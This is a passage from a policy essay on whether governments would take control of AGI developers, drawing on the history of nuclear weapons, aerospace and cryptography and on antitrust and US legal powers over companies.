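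The two men wanted different things. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%, and that Trump hoped Americans would like AI better if they profited from it. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, reports that Altman suggested 5% from each leading company. A stake that small would leave the managers in charge, whereas half the shares, with votes and board seats, could give the government control. It was also uncertain whether the stakes would make money, since Lichtenberg notes that OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029.

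Adam Thierer rejected both kinds of ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argued that officials who owned part of the industry would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support, which would harm competition and free speech. In his view, broad taxes and general regulations could address the same worries. This answers Trump well, because a tax can share out profits without making the government a shareholder in companies it regulates. It is less convincing for someone who fears a catastrophe, since a general rule may come too late.

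Others proposed going beyond a stake. In August, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued that the government should nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if investors rejected them, and align their models with democratic values. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wanted to take the companies without paying for them. He described AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and proposed using the Defense Production Act. As evidence, he cited an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

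Ackerman also suspected that such warnings might be sales talk, and wondered whether the companies were dangerous, fraudulent or both. The case for seizure depends heavily on the answer, since a government has little reason to take over a company whose claims about its technology are false. Ackerman also objected that AI was becoming embedded in the security state. Seizing the companies under a defence law could easily put the security state in charge of them.

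### Facts and trust

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could compare how well companies and government laboratories protect secrets, or whether a few large safety teams find more errors than many small ones. Whether one project could gain lasting power over everyone else is also a factual question, but the answer may come too late to be useful. Forethought admits that nobody knows how fast or how concentrated an intelligence explosion would be.

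Evidence of this kind would do little to settle the disagreement between Bernie Sanders and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, over government equity in AI companies. Both expect an owner to influence what the companies do, but they disagree about whom to trust with that power. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sanders wants the government to be able to block decisions that harm Americans, while Sacks fears it would use AI for surveillance and to "curate reality".

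Altman and Anthropic were similarly divided during their dealings with the Pentagon in early 2026. Altman said it might have been better for AGI to be a government project. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) describes his belief that elected governments should outrank private companies, and contrasts it with Anthropic's apparent belief that it has a duty to check a government that conflicts with its mission. Altman was negotiating with the Pentagon at the time. His deference also had limits, as he called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent".

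Trust in a government can change at the next election, but a takeover might outlast several presidents. Forethought therefore suggests starting any multinational project under a temporary agreement that its members would have to renegotiate after a fixed number of years. Like Bostrom's foreign keys, this would reduce how much people had to trust a project's first leaders. With either approach, other countries would still need enough power to enforce the terms against whoever held the most capable AI.

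## What the history of nuclear weapons shows about takeover

Writers on AI strategy have used the atomic bomb more than any other example to predict or propose a government takeover. Between 1939 and 1946, American bomb research moved from a few university laboratories to the army, and then to a civilian agency with a legal monopoly. This history gives some support to people who expect governments to take control of AGI once they understand the stakes. But the American government took more than three years to commit to the bomb, and there was no bomb industry for it to take over.

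### From fission to the army

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, one of the central ideas behind the atomic bomb, in London in 1933. If one neutron could make an atom release two more, each of those could do the same to another atom, and the reaction would grow until it released enormous energy. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and offered it to the British state to keep secret. The British had accepted it by 1936, according to AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, suggests that Szilard wanted military experts to read the patent and pay for research. They didn't, and Britain owned the patent for almost three years without doing anything with it. Wellerstein thinks the experts had good reason not to, because nobody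 yet knew of a nuclear process that would work this way.

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938, and the news became public the next month. Within about a week, three other physicists or teams saw that a chain reaction might be possible, as Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Szilard asked them not to publish. Enrico Fermi disagreed but gave way when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and published in March and April. By the end of April, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes a 72-page study of Szilard by Katja Grace, says that Joliot-Curie's publication led several powers to start weapons programmes.

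Szilard also persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. The letter, which Physics World's *Leo Szilard* dates to 2 August 1939, warned that Germany might be working on a bomb. That October, Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs to fund experiments testing whether a bomb or a reactor was feasible. The committee had very little money. The whole American programme spent only $15 million before September 1942, less than 1% of its eventual cost.

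In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD reported that an atomic bomb was practical. Briggs, whose committee controlled the American work, filed his copy without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and spent his visit persuading influential American scientists that the report was right. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, then took over the work from Briggs's committee. Roosevelt approved a larger effort in October 1941. The army joined in the summer of 1942, and in September General Leslie Groves took command of what became known as the Manhattan Project.

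Historians can disagree about when the takeover happened. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, date the start of the project to October 1941, while Ord dates the major commitment to September 1942. By Ord's date, the government had hesitated for about 44 months after the news of fission, and it then needed only 34 months to test a bomb. Even after Oliphant's visit, the government took about a year to put a general in charge, in wartime and with no owner to resist. That year is longer than the nine months officials would have before the crossover in Bostrom's example.

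### What persuaded the government

Accounts differ on how much Einstein's letter achieved. Physics World says that it eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Ord gives Szilard the largest role in getting the American government involved, but calls the resulting commitment quite limited. Grace's study found that the Uranium Committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Wellerstein goes further and doubts that the bomb would have come any later without the letter, though he allows that the committee may have kept some useful scientists from going into other war work. The spending fits Wellerstein's view best, since it stayed tiny until well after the British report arrived.

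The early history of the atomic bomb fits poorly with Bostrom's prediction that governments would move towards nationalization once prestigious scientists thought superintelligence might be close. Einstein, the most famous scientist in the world, warned President Roosevelt about the bomb, and Roosevelt responded by setting up a small committee, which later mislaid its most important piece of evidence.

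The British MAUD report seems to have succeeded because it estimated how much uranium a bomb would need and how much a plant would cost. In 1939 a French physicist had estimated that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium, or 13 tons with a shell to reflect neutrons back into the uranium. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Britain, calculated that a pound or two of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, might be enough. The MAUD report raised this to about 10 kilograms and estimated that a plant able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million.

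The report's estimate of the material needed was roughly right, but the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much as it had predicted. In late 1942 Bush still expected the whole project to cost $400 million, about a fifth of the final bill. The government committed to the project based on cost estimates that were far too low, and accurate estimates might have delayed that commitment further.

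Officials considering AGI have no calculation like the one Frisch and Peierls made. Researchers can measure how AI systems improve with more computing power, but they cannot tell from these measurements how much improvement would amount to AGI. Officials do have better evidence than Roosevelt had in another respect. Ord argues that one of the most valuable nuclear secrets was that a bomb could work, because governments were reluctant to pay for something that might fail. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima showed that a bomb worked. By 2023 any official could try a capable chatbot at home, although that did not prove that AGI was close.

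Much of the persuasion also came from the war. By September 1942 the United States had been fighting for nine months, and many of its scientists feared that Germany was ahead. All five of the major powers that tried to build a bomb during the war did so through the state. This is weaker evidence that governments take charge of decisive weapons than five independent cases would be, because the same war drove them all. Only the United States made a very large commitment before Hiroshima, and Germany cut its programme back in 1942 after its physicists failed to press the case for expanding it.

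### Public plants and private operators

The American programme cost $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. At its peak in 1944 it took about 0.4% of the country's economic output. It employed a little over 125,000 people in June 1944. Conditions were bad and many workers left, so about 500,000 people worked on it at some point.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to factories. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium-235, took 60%, and the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, took another 20%. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took 4%. Scientists cost little by comparison, but Ord points out that they were scarce, and the government could not have hired many more at any price.

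The army did not have the staff to run the Manhattan Project's plants, so it hired companies. The chemical firm DuPont built and operated Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It took the job reluctantly, because critics had attacked it between the wars for profiting from explosives, and it left soon after the war, when General Electric took over. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. The government owned the plants and everything they made.

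The Manhattan Project was a government project with largely private staff and managers, which weakens the argument that governments lack the skills to run one. However, DuPont gave up very little by taking part. It lent its engineers for a few years while its ordinary business carried on, and it had never expected to sell plutonium. A government that took command of an AI developer would take the product the whole company depended on.

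The army also bought uranium ore and patent claims from private owners. In September 1942 it purchased about 1,200 tons of rich ore that a Belgian mining company had shipped to Staten Island for safety. Szilard signed over his patent claims in 1943, under pressure from Groves. These were the wartime project's closest equivalents to taking over a private bomb business, though neither was very close.

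### A legal monopoly, and its partial end

After the war, Congress had to decide who would control nuclear technology. The army-backed May-Johnson Bill of October 1945 would have left the military with a great deal of power. The McMahon Bill of December proposed civilian control. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 strengthened support for military control, but a revised McMahon Bill became the Atomic Energy Act that August.

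The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the army on 1 January 1947. The Commission owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the facilities that could produce it. Congress revoked private patents that were useful only for weapons or for making their fuel, and promised compensation. It also made information about bomb design and nuclear fuel secret automatically, or "born secret", as lawyers call it. A physicist who worked out a new weapon design at home would have produced a state secret, even if no official had ever seen it.

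People who predict the nationalization of AGI usually imagine a monopoly this complete. Congress could easily create the nuclear monopoly because private owners had almost nothing to lose. When companies began to see a future in nuclear power, Congress loosened the rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them own reactors under licence and gave approved firms access to secret information. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964 and never gave up control of weapons.

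The government monopoly over civilian reactors lasted only eight years, and it began to weaken before nuclear power had earned much money. AI was already a large business before most officials thought of it as dangerous, so any attempt to create a similar monopoly would face pressure for private access from the first day.

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan used nuclear weapons as one of four historical cases in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2017 study from Harvard's Belfer Center. They concluded that radical changes in technology lead governments to consider radical policies, and that a government has to promote commercial activity as well as restrain it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 illustrates the first lesson, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 illustrates the second.

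Zaidi and Dafoe reached a conclusion similar to the first by studying American proposals for international control. In March 1946 a State Department committee suggested that a United Nations authority should own every uranium mine, refinery and dangerous nuclear plant in the world. Three months later the United States adopted a version of this as official policy, though Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it, had changed the plan to leave mines and refineries in private hands. If a frightened government could propose this much, it is conceivable that one would nationalize a few AI laboratories. But the proposal had failed by the end of the year, and Zaidi and Dafoe found that much of its official support had been weak or cynical.

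### Who gained from secrecy

Wellerstein describes how nuclear secrecy developed gradually between 1939 and 1943. It began with individual physicists who chose not to publish, spread to the journals, passed to civilian officials and finally reached the army. Nobody expected it to become permanent. AI companies had started to withhold their methods by 2023, and a government that wanted more secrecy could build on this practice.

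Secrecy gave Groves much of his power. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how he was first responsible for building factories, then took control of research, weapon design, security and intelligence, and finally gained a say in high policy. He could win arguments by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the evidence. After the war he usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed that the United States and its allies could corner the world's uranium. He would not explain this reason because the effort to corner uranium was secret. In 1944 Bush and a colleague had warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

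The lack of information also affected other parts of the government. In January 1946, military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. A government that takes over AGI because it doubts a company will use it wisely may likewise find that only a few of its own officials know enough to judge how it should be used.

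The scientists lost influence as the state became more committed. In 1941 Bush told them not to discuss policy. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had a chance to surrender with full knowledge of the terms. The petition never reached Truman, and Groves dismissed many of the signatories. In a later study, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis blame such failures on the scientists' distance from power. In *Linkpost*, a review of that study, Langosco (2022) agrees that people who want influence must understand the institutions they work in, but is less sure that only decision-makers can reliably affect a decision. AI researchers who expect a takeover might at least settle, before they move to a government site, what say they will have there.

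Despite all this secrecy, Soviet spies collected perhaps 10,000 pages and probably saved the Soviet bomb project one or two years. Ord suspects that even an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals within two months to two years. If he is right, a government could not count on a takeover to protect a long lead, though a shorter lead might still matter during an intelligence explosion.

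Britain's experience is a warning for anyone who would join a multinational AGI project as a junior partner. Britain merged its work into the American programme and sent scientists to Los Alamos, and Ord thinks the United States probably could not have built the bomb during the war without British help. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed to keep cooperating, but Truman did not know about the agreement when he took office, and he later ignored it. The 1946 Act then cut Britain off from most nuclear information, so it had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

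### How much of this applied to AI by 2023

Ord, like Zaidi and Dafoe, warns against treating the history of the bomb as a forecast. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so how people made decisions is better evidence than the result. Some of the conditions behind those decisions had returned by 2023.

| Condition | The bomb, 1939 to 1946 | AI by 2023 |
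|---|---|---|
| Expert warnings | Physicists alerted Roosevelt in 1939 | Leading researchers and company heads warned publicly of human extinction |
| Foreign rival | Germany, then the Soviet Union | China |
| War between the rivals | Yes, until 1945 | No |
| Proof of the danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No comparable disaster |
| Main developers | Universities, then states | Private companies |
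| Scarce input | Uranium | Advanced chips |
| Civilian market | Almost none | Large and growing fast |

The warnings and the rivalry made governments more likely to take notice, but the absence of war probably matters more than either. In 1942 the Manhattan Project was a small addition to a huge war effort. It eventually cost about as much as nine days of American military spending, and few people could object to secrecy or to orders from a general. A peacetime president would have to defend every part of a similar project for AGI.

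Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. By 2023 one Taiwanese company made nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the United States was already restricting their sale to China. Chips may be easier to control than uranium, which turned out to be plentiful in low-grade ore. But companies had already bought advanced chips in large numbers for ordinary business, while hardly anyone in 1942 needed tons of purified uranium. Outsiders can also learn little about the work inside a data centre, though nuclear work was sometimes hard to monitor too. In 1943 American scientists feared that Germany had been running reactors for years and might poison Allied food with radioactive material, but the Germans had never got a reactor to work.

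AI also differs from the bomb in that private companies are willing to fund it. No company in 1942 would have spent $1.8 billion on a weapon that might fail and that it could sell only to the government. In 2023 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment, several times the cost of the Manhattan Project in modern prices, though much of it had nothing to do with AI. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb*, an essay from August 2023, suggests that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, and probably in several countries at about the same time. Private AI developers would continue without a government project, so a state has less need to start one and more to gain from taking over a developer.

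## What the history of aerospace and cryptography shows about takeover

The army had no private bomb industry to take over in 1942, so we learn little from nuclear history about how a government treats companies and researchers that already have what it wants. Aerospace and cryptography are better evidence. The US government paid for most early American rockets, remained the aerospace industry's main customer and kept firm control of it without owning it. In cryptography, the science of making messages unreadable to outsiders, the government began with a near-monopoly and lost it within about 25 years. Leung tested her model on these two cases and a third, biotechnology.

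### Public money and private satellites

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The American government wanted to regain the military lead and repair its prestige, and within ten months it passed a law creating NASA, a civilian space agency. NASA inherited 8,000 employees and three laboratories from an older aeronautics agency, and soon absorbed the army's ballistic missile agency. These transfers were between government bodies, so they took nothing from private owners.

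Communications satellites were different because private companies had started first. Hughes Aircraft and AT&T spent their own money on early designs, and a hearing in March 1959 persuaded members of Congress that the companies were ahead of the government's programmes. In 1962 Congress considered three bills. One gave the satellite system to the existing telecommunications companies, and another gave it to the state. Congress passed the third, from the Kennedy administration, which created a new private company called Comsat with a near-monopoly. Comsat was meant to make a profit, but under the president's supervision and with guidance from the State Department, while NASA launched its satellites at cost. Congress had therefore chosen a private company under government direction over state ownership of a strategic technology, at the height of the Cold War.

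According to Leung, the government later gave NASA's Space Shuttle a legal monopoly on civilian launches, so companies that built single-use rockets had to wind down production. In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew, and NASA grounded the rest of the fleet. President Reagan ended the monopoly that December and invited private launch companies back. A government AGI project that pushed out private developers would carry a similar risk, since one accident or technical dead end could leave the country without a working alternative.

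By 1996, commercial revenue from space had overtaken government revenue, 53% to 47%. Even so, Leung doubts that the aerospace industry could have supported itself without government orders. SpaceX, which presented itself as a new kind of space company, took its first outside investment from DARPA in 2004 and later relied on a NASA cargo contract to stay stable. Companies this dependent on the government rarely fought it. Aerospace researchers were even less likely to fight the government, because nearly all of them worked for the state or its contractors.

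### Mergers and antitrust law

When the Cold War ended, the Pentagon needed fewer weapons and wanted fewer companies making them. In 1993 Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told contractors' chief executives at a dinner that the coming budgets could not support all their companies and that the government would let some fail. The Pentagon encouraged mergers without having to order them, partly by letting merging companies charge some of their reorganization costs to defence contracts. Lockheed joined with Martin Marietta in 1995, Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and by the Pentagon's later count 51 large contractors became five.

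This is probably the best precedent for a government combining AI developers without a new law. But it worked because the companies had one main customer, which was about to buy less. AI developers have many customers besides the government and rapidly growing sales, so a president who told them there were too many of them would have much less leverage.

Antitrust law, which restricts mergers and agreements between competitors, could also get in the way. O'Keefe's *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (2020) examined twelve American cases since 1916 in which national security affected how the government applied that law. O'Keefe was then working on policy at OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the subject.

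In the case most relevant to a merger of AI developers, the U.S. government persuaded rival oil companies to form a joint venture, partly on the companies' terms. In June 1952 President Truman ordered a criminal investigation of seven companies that he believed were running an international oil cartel. Iran had nationalized its oil industry the year before, and the State Department wanted the same companies to form a consortium that would bring Iranian oil back to the market. Truman reduced the case to a civil suit. The companies had enough oil elsewhere, and they told the Eisenhower administration that they would join only in the interest of national security and only with antitrust immunity for producing Iranian oil. They got the immunity, and the Justice Department dropped its last claims in 1968.

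National security arguments did not always prevail. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the attorney general to drop a suit to break up AT&T, whose network he called the most important one serving the country's strategic forces. Reagan sided with the Justice Department, and AT&T agreed to the break-up the following year. O'Keefe concludes that economic arguments have gained weight over time where they conflict with security. The trend is not very firm, because there are only twelve cases and they point in different directions. In 1984, for example, Reagan halted an investigation of transatlantic airlines to placate Britain.

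A government might also use antitrust law as a threat, for example by offering to drop a case against a developer that joined a national project. O'Keefe found only one case in which the US government had actively enforced the law for an unrelated security purpose. The Eisenhower administration postponed a suit against United Fruit while Guatemala's left-wing government was seizing the company's land. It revived the suit after a US-backed coup in 1954, partly to show that it did not serve the company. O'Keefe acknowledges that there may be no accessible records of such sensitive dealings, so private threats could be more common than the study suggests.

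The Pentagon wanted to keep antitrust review even for its own suppliers. In 1994 its Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, rejected an exemption for defence mergers because review protected the Pentagon from suppliers powerful enough to raise their prices. In 1998 the Justice Department, with the Pentagon's support, sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, and the companies abandoned the deal. The Pentagon had encouraged mergers until it risked depending on too few suppliers, a problem that a single merged AGI developer would create from the start.

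### The satellite export rules of 1999

The one serious fight between aerospace companies and the government was over whether American satellite makers could use cheap Chinese rockets. The government feared that the companies' engineers would help China improve its missiles.

For several years the companies mostly got their way. In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed sanctions on China for passing missile technology to Pakistan, which held up several large satellite contracts. The companies lobbied hard and won exemptions by January 1994. The administration lifted the sanctions that October, and two months later Clinton chose the head of Hughes to lead his export council. In 1996 satellite export licensing moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which was friendlier to business.

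A scandal quickly reversed these gains. In April 1998 it emerged that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes for helping Chinese engineers work out why their rockets had failed. That autumn Congress classed commercial satellites, their parts and related research as munitions, regardless of the buyer. From 1999 the new rules delayed even shipments of screws to international projects. Loral eventually paid $20 million and Hughes $32 million to settle their cases. The investigations had not produced conclusive evidence against them, but both companies needed future licences from the government.

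The government won completely, but it is hard to say how much its victory hurt American industry. Leung reports that American companies' share of the world market for satellite components fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999. Most of that period came before the new rules, so they can't explain most of the fall. The timing of the rules better fits her figures for the satellite market as a whole, where the American share fell from 65% between 1997 and 1999 to 40% in 2001 and 2002. But the American share of the launch market fell even more steeply, from 50% in 2000 to 20% in 2002, so foreign competition was probably responsible for part of the loss. Individual decisions are clearer evidence of harm. In 2003, for example, Telesat Canada bought satellites from a French company because it did not want to risk licensing problems with its usual American suppliers.

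The rules did not keep China out of space either. China put an astronaut into orbit in 2003 and destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007. Even so, Congress did not let the president take commercial satellites off the munitions list until 2013. The rules had taken months to pass and about 14 years to undo, so even AI companies that seem to have influence in Washington could face restrictions that arrive quickly and last for years.

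### How the NSA lost its monopoly

Until the 1970s nearly all serious cryptographers in the United States worked for the government, most of them at the NSA. The agency wanted strong codes for American secrets and weak ones for anyone whose messages it hoped to read. It could pursue both aims as long as nobody else understood the subject well.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography. Before then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which was manageable for an army with couriers but not for strangers doing business. With the new method, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon found a practical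 way to do this. In their system, called RSA, a user multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the result. Multiplying the primes is fast, but nobody knew a fast way to recover from the result the two primes, which an eavesdropper would need to read the messages.

British government cryptographers had discovered the same methods a few years earlier and kept them secret until 1997. Their head start gave the state no control, because researchers without access to classified work reached the same results. The research required no uranium or launch site, and the idea fitted into a short paper.

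The NSA tried several ways to keep control of cryptography research. In 1977 it told the National Science Foundation, the main funder of public cryptography research, that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control over such work. A foundation official challenged this, and the NSA settled for a chance to review grant proposals. That July an NSA employee warned an engineering society that papers on encryption at its upcoming conference could break export law. The organizers passed the warning to the speakers, but several universities supported their professors and the conference went ahead.

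In 1978 the National Security Agency turned to the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government classify a patent application. It obtained secrecy orders against George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and Carl Nicolai, an independent researcher. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the agency withdrew them. The following year its director, Bobby Ray Inman, argued openly that research on encryption should be secret from birth, like nuclear weapons data. The American Association for the Advancement of Science condemned such restrictions.

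The NSA and researchers settled on a voluntary system in which researchers could send the agency their papers before publication. Many did, and the agency reportedly suggested changes to fewer than 10%. When it asked Xerox to suppress a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's scientists, Xerox complied, but a reviewer leaked the paper online and the NSA gave up. Researchers had won most of this contest within about five years, mainly by refusing to keep quiet.

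Companies were easier to influence. In the 1970s the government adopted a code designed by IBM as the Data Encryption Standard, for use by businesses as well as government offices. At the NSA's insistence, IBM cut the key by more than half, to 56 bits. Each bit removed halved the number of possible keys, leaving about 72 quadrillion, few enough for an attacker with sufficient computing power to try them all. In 1998 a civil liberties group broke the standard this way with a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build.

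### The Clipper chip and the end of export limits

By the early 1990s the government could no longer hope to keep strong encryption from the public, so it tried to preserve its ability to decrypt communications. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of each chip's key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to a call. Companies did not have to use the chip, but the government offered them easier export licences if they did. AT&T agreed to put the chip in its products.

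The government received 320 comments on the Clipper chip proposal, and all but two were negative, including one from the Department of Energy. Companies doubted that foreigners would buy a telephone the US government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption without giving police access. Each chip sent a block of data that would let police recover the key to the call, and the receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum. Because a checksum of that length has only 65,536 possible values, a caller could try random blocks until a false one passed. The Justice Department bought 9,000 of the devices, and everyone else bought fewer than 8,000. The project had failed by late 1995. A successor in 1996, which left the keys with private companies, also failed.

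Export controls were a stronger tool. Companies could sell strong encryption at home but only much weaker products abroad, and many made a single weak version for both markets. By the mid-1990s the controls were becoming hard to defend, because one industry count found 210 encryption products made outside the United States and 288 made inside it.

Two Americans also challenged the controls directly. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, which soon spread around the world. Prosecutors investigated him for three years under export law before dropping the case in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, sued the government in 1995, arguing that the licensing rules violated his freedom of speech. A trial court and then an appeals panel agreed with him. The appeals court withdrew the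 panel's decision so that more judges could hear the case, but the government changed the rules before those judges reached a decision. Bernstein's victory therefore never became a binding precedent.

The government eased the export rules in 1998 and gave companies much more freedom in January 2000, 24 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper. Companies, researchers and civil liberties groups had beaten the NSA and the FBI, with years of support from members of Congress such as Maria Cantwell and Patrick Leahy. The controls had still achieved something. The FBI argued that they had slowed the spread of encryption, and a delay of several years may be very valuable to an intelligence agency. A government that wanted only to slow the spread of AI until it had secured its own position might not much mind losing in the end.

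The NSA kept weakening commercial encryption in secret after 2000, as documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, showed in 2013. Reuters reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make a flawed random number generator the default in one of its products. By then private companies were also doing much of the government's intelligence work, and contracts with them took up about 70% of the intelligence budget. Observers of cryptography in 2000 thought the argument was over, and anyone who judges a state's control over AI developers only by public disputes could make the same mistake.

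### How well the cases fitted Leung's model

The government intervened less in biotechnology than in either of these cases. It paid for early research without directing it closely, and in the 1970s scientists dealt with the first fears about genetic engineering largely by regulating themselves. An international ban on biological weapons gave the military little reason to seek a lead. Heavy restrictions came mostly after 2001, when someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists. The government then limited which foreigners could work with dangerous organisms, tightened export rules and set up a board to advise on risky experiments. It also paid companies to develop defences against biological attack, but it did not take them over.

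Leung compared all three histories with the relationships her model predicts. Some of the predictions held in every case and others in only one.

| Prediction as the technology matures | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state relies more on firms' technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state tries harder to stop firms spreading it abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state tries harder to stop researchers spreading knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
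| Firms face a growing backlash for selling to the state | No | No | Yes |
| Researchers clash more with firms over ethics | No | Yes | No |

The first two rows matter most for takeover. Some of the other entries are debatable. For example, Leung records no growing conflict between the state and aerospace researchers, although the law behind the 1999 export rules treated even academic research on satellites as munitions.

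Leung attributes the departures from her model to three factors it omitted. The first is whether a technology began in defence or civilian research, which affects how early the state worries about security. The second is whether firms need the state as a customer. Aerospace firms did, and their case fitted the model worst. The third is how closely the public watches a firm.

These explanations are plausible, but Leung arrived at them after seeing where the model had failed. With three extra explanations for three cases, little could prove the model wrong. The explanations also point to different conclusions about AI, which depended on military research money in its early decades but now sells mainly to private customers.

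### What the choice of cases leaves out

The American government did not nationalize an industry in any of Leung's three cases, but that result partly reflects the choice of cases. Other countries have nationalized aerospace companies. France took over much of its military aircraft industry in the late 1930s. Britain nationalized the engine maker Rolls-Royce in 1971, after the cost of a new engine bankrupted it, and most of its aircraft makers in 1977. Someone studying aerospace in those countries might have concluded that state ownership was a normal stage in the industry's development.

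Leung's history of aerospace is also limited by its starting date of 1957, which leaves out both world wars. In April 1942 President Roosevelt ordered the navy to seize Brewster Aeronautical, a private company that was failing to deliver enough aircraft, and the navy ran it for several weeks until new managers took over. The seizure was small and brief, but it happened in the same country and to the same kind of company as in Leung's history.

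Choosing technologies with many uses across the economy creates a less obvious problem. If a state monopolizes a technology early enough, companies have little chance to find other uses for it. The technology may then seem too narrow to count as general-purpose and drop out of the comparison because the state took it over. Nuclear technology might have had fairly few uses anyway. Still, cases chosen for their large commercial markets will tend to be ones where governments left room for private business.

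In addition, nobody in Washington thought Hughes or RSA might soon be able to dominate every country in the world. The cases are good evidence about how the American government treats valuable, fairly dangerous technology in peacetime, but much weaker evidence about how it would behave if officials believed a company was months away from AGI.

### Whether governments always gain control

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) goes well beyond Leung, arguing that AI is coming under government authority as a matter of structural logic, and that the same has happened to every technology with civilian and military uses that changed the balance of power between states. In Grogan's main example, the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 and excluded it from government contracts.

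Cryptography is an obvious test of the claim about state takeover, since it has affected the outcome of wars and had both military and civilian uses by the 1970s. If the claim is about the technology as a whole, cryptography contradicts it. Governments controlled the field at first but later lost that control. A 2016 survey found 865 encryption products from 55 countries, 546 of them made outside the United States.

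The claim is much easier to defend if it covers only security uses. The NSA never stopped deciding which codes could protect military secrets, but a government can choose what its own military uses without taking over an industry. Excluding Anthropic from government contracts was also a customer's decision. Losing those contracts would have ruined most aerospace companies, but a developer with large private sales can survive it.

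Grogan also argues that a government with its own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, doesn't depend on the company that made it, because the company can't withdraw the model or change the terms of use. That is true, and it makes a takeover seem less necessary to governments. However, foreign governments can download the same model, just as foreigners could download Zimmermann's program, and having a copy doesn't let a state control how others use theirs.

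Grogan expects a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified version for national security. Cryptography had such a split for decades, with secret codes for the government and public ones for everyone else, but the gap later narrowed. In 2001 the United States adopted a public encryption standard by two Belgians, whose design had won an open international competition. Two years later the NSA approved it for protecting top-secret information.

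## Whether the United States had the legal power to take over a developer

The laws that the NSA used against cryptographers in the 1970s were still in force when officials began to worry about AI, and so were some stronger laws that Congress had written for the Korean War. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviewed ten such powers and ranked them by how likely the government was to use each on AI for national security. Export controls came third, secrecy orders sixth and the Defense Production Act eighth. A law making some AI research secret from the moment it is created, like nuclear weapons data, came last, partly because many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional.

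The review left out wartime and crisis powers and any new law Congress might pass. These omissions were reasonable in a survey of peacetime policy, but they excluded most of the ways a government could seize a company.

### Demands for information

The mildest power comes from Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs. Fischer and colleagues covered other parts of Title VII, such as the review of foreign investments, but not this power.

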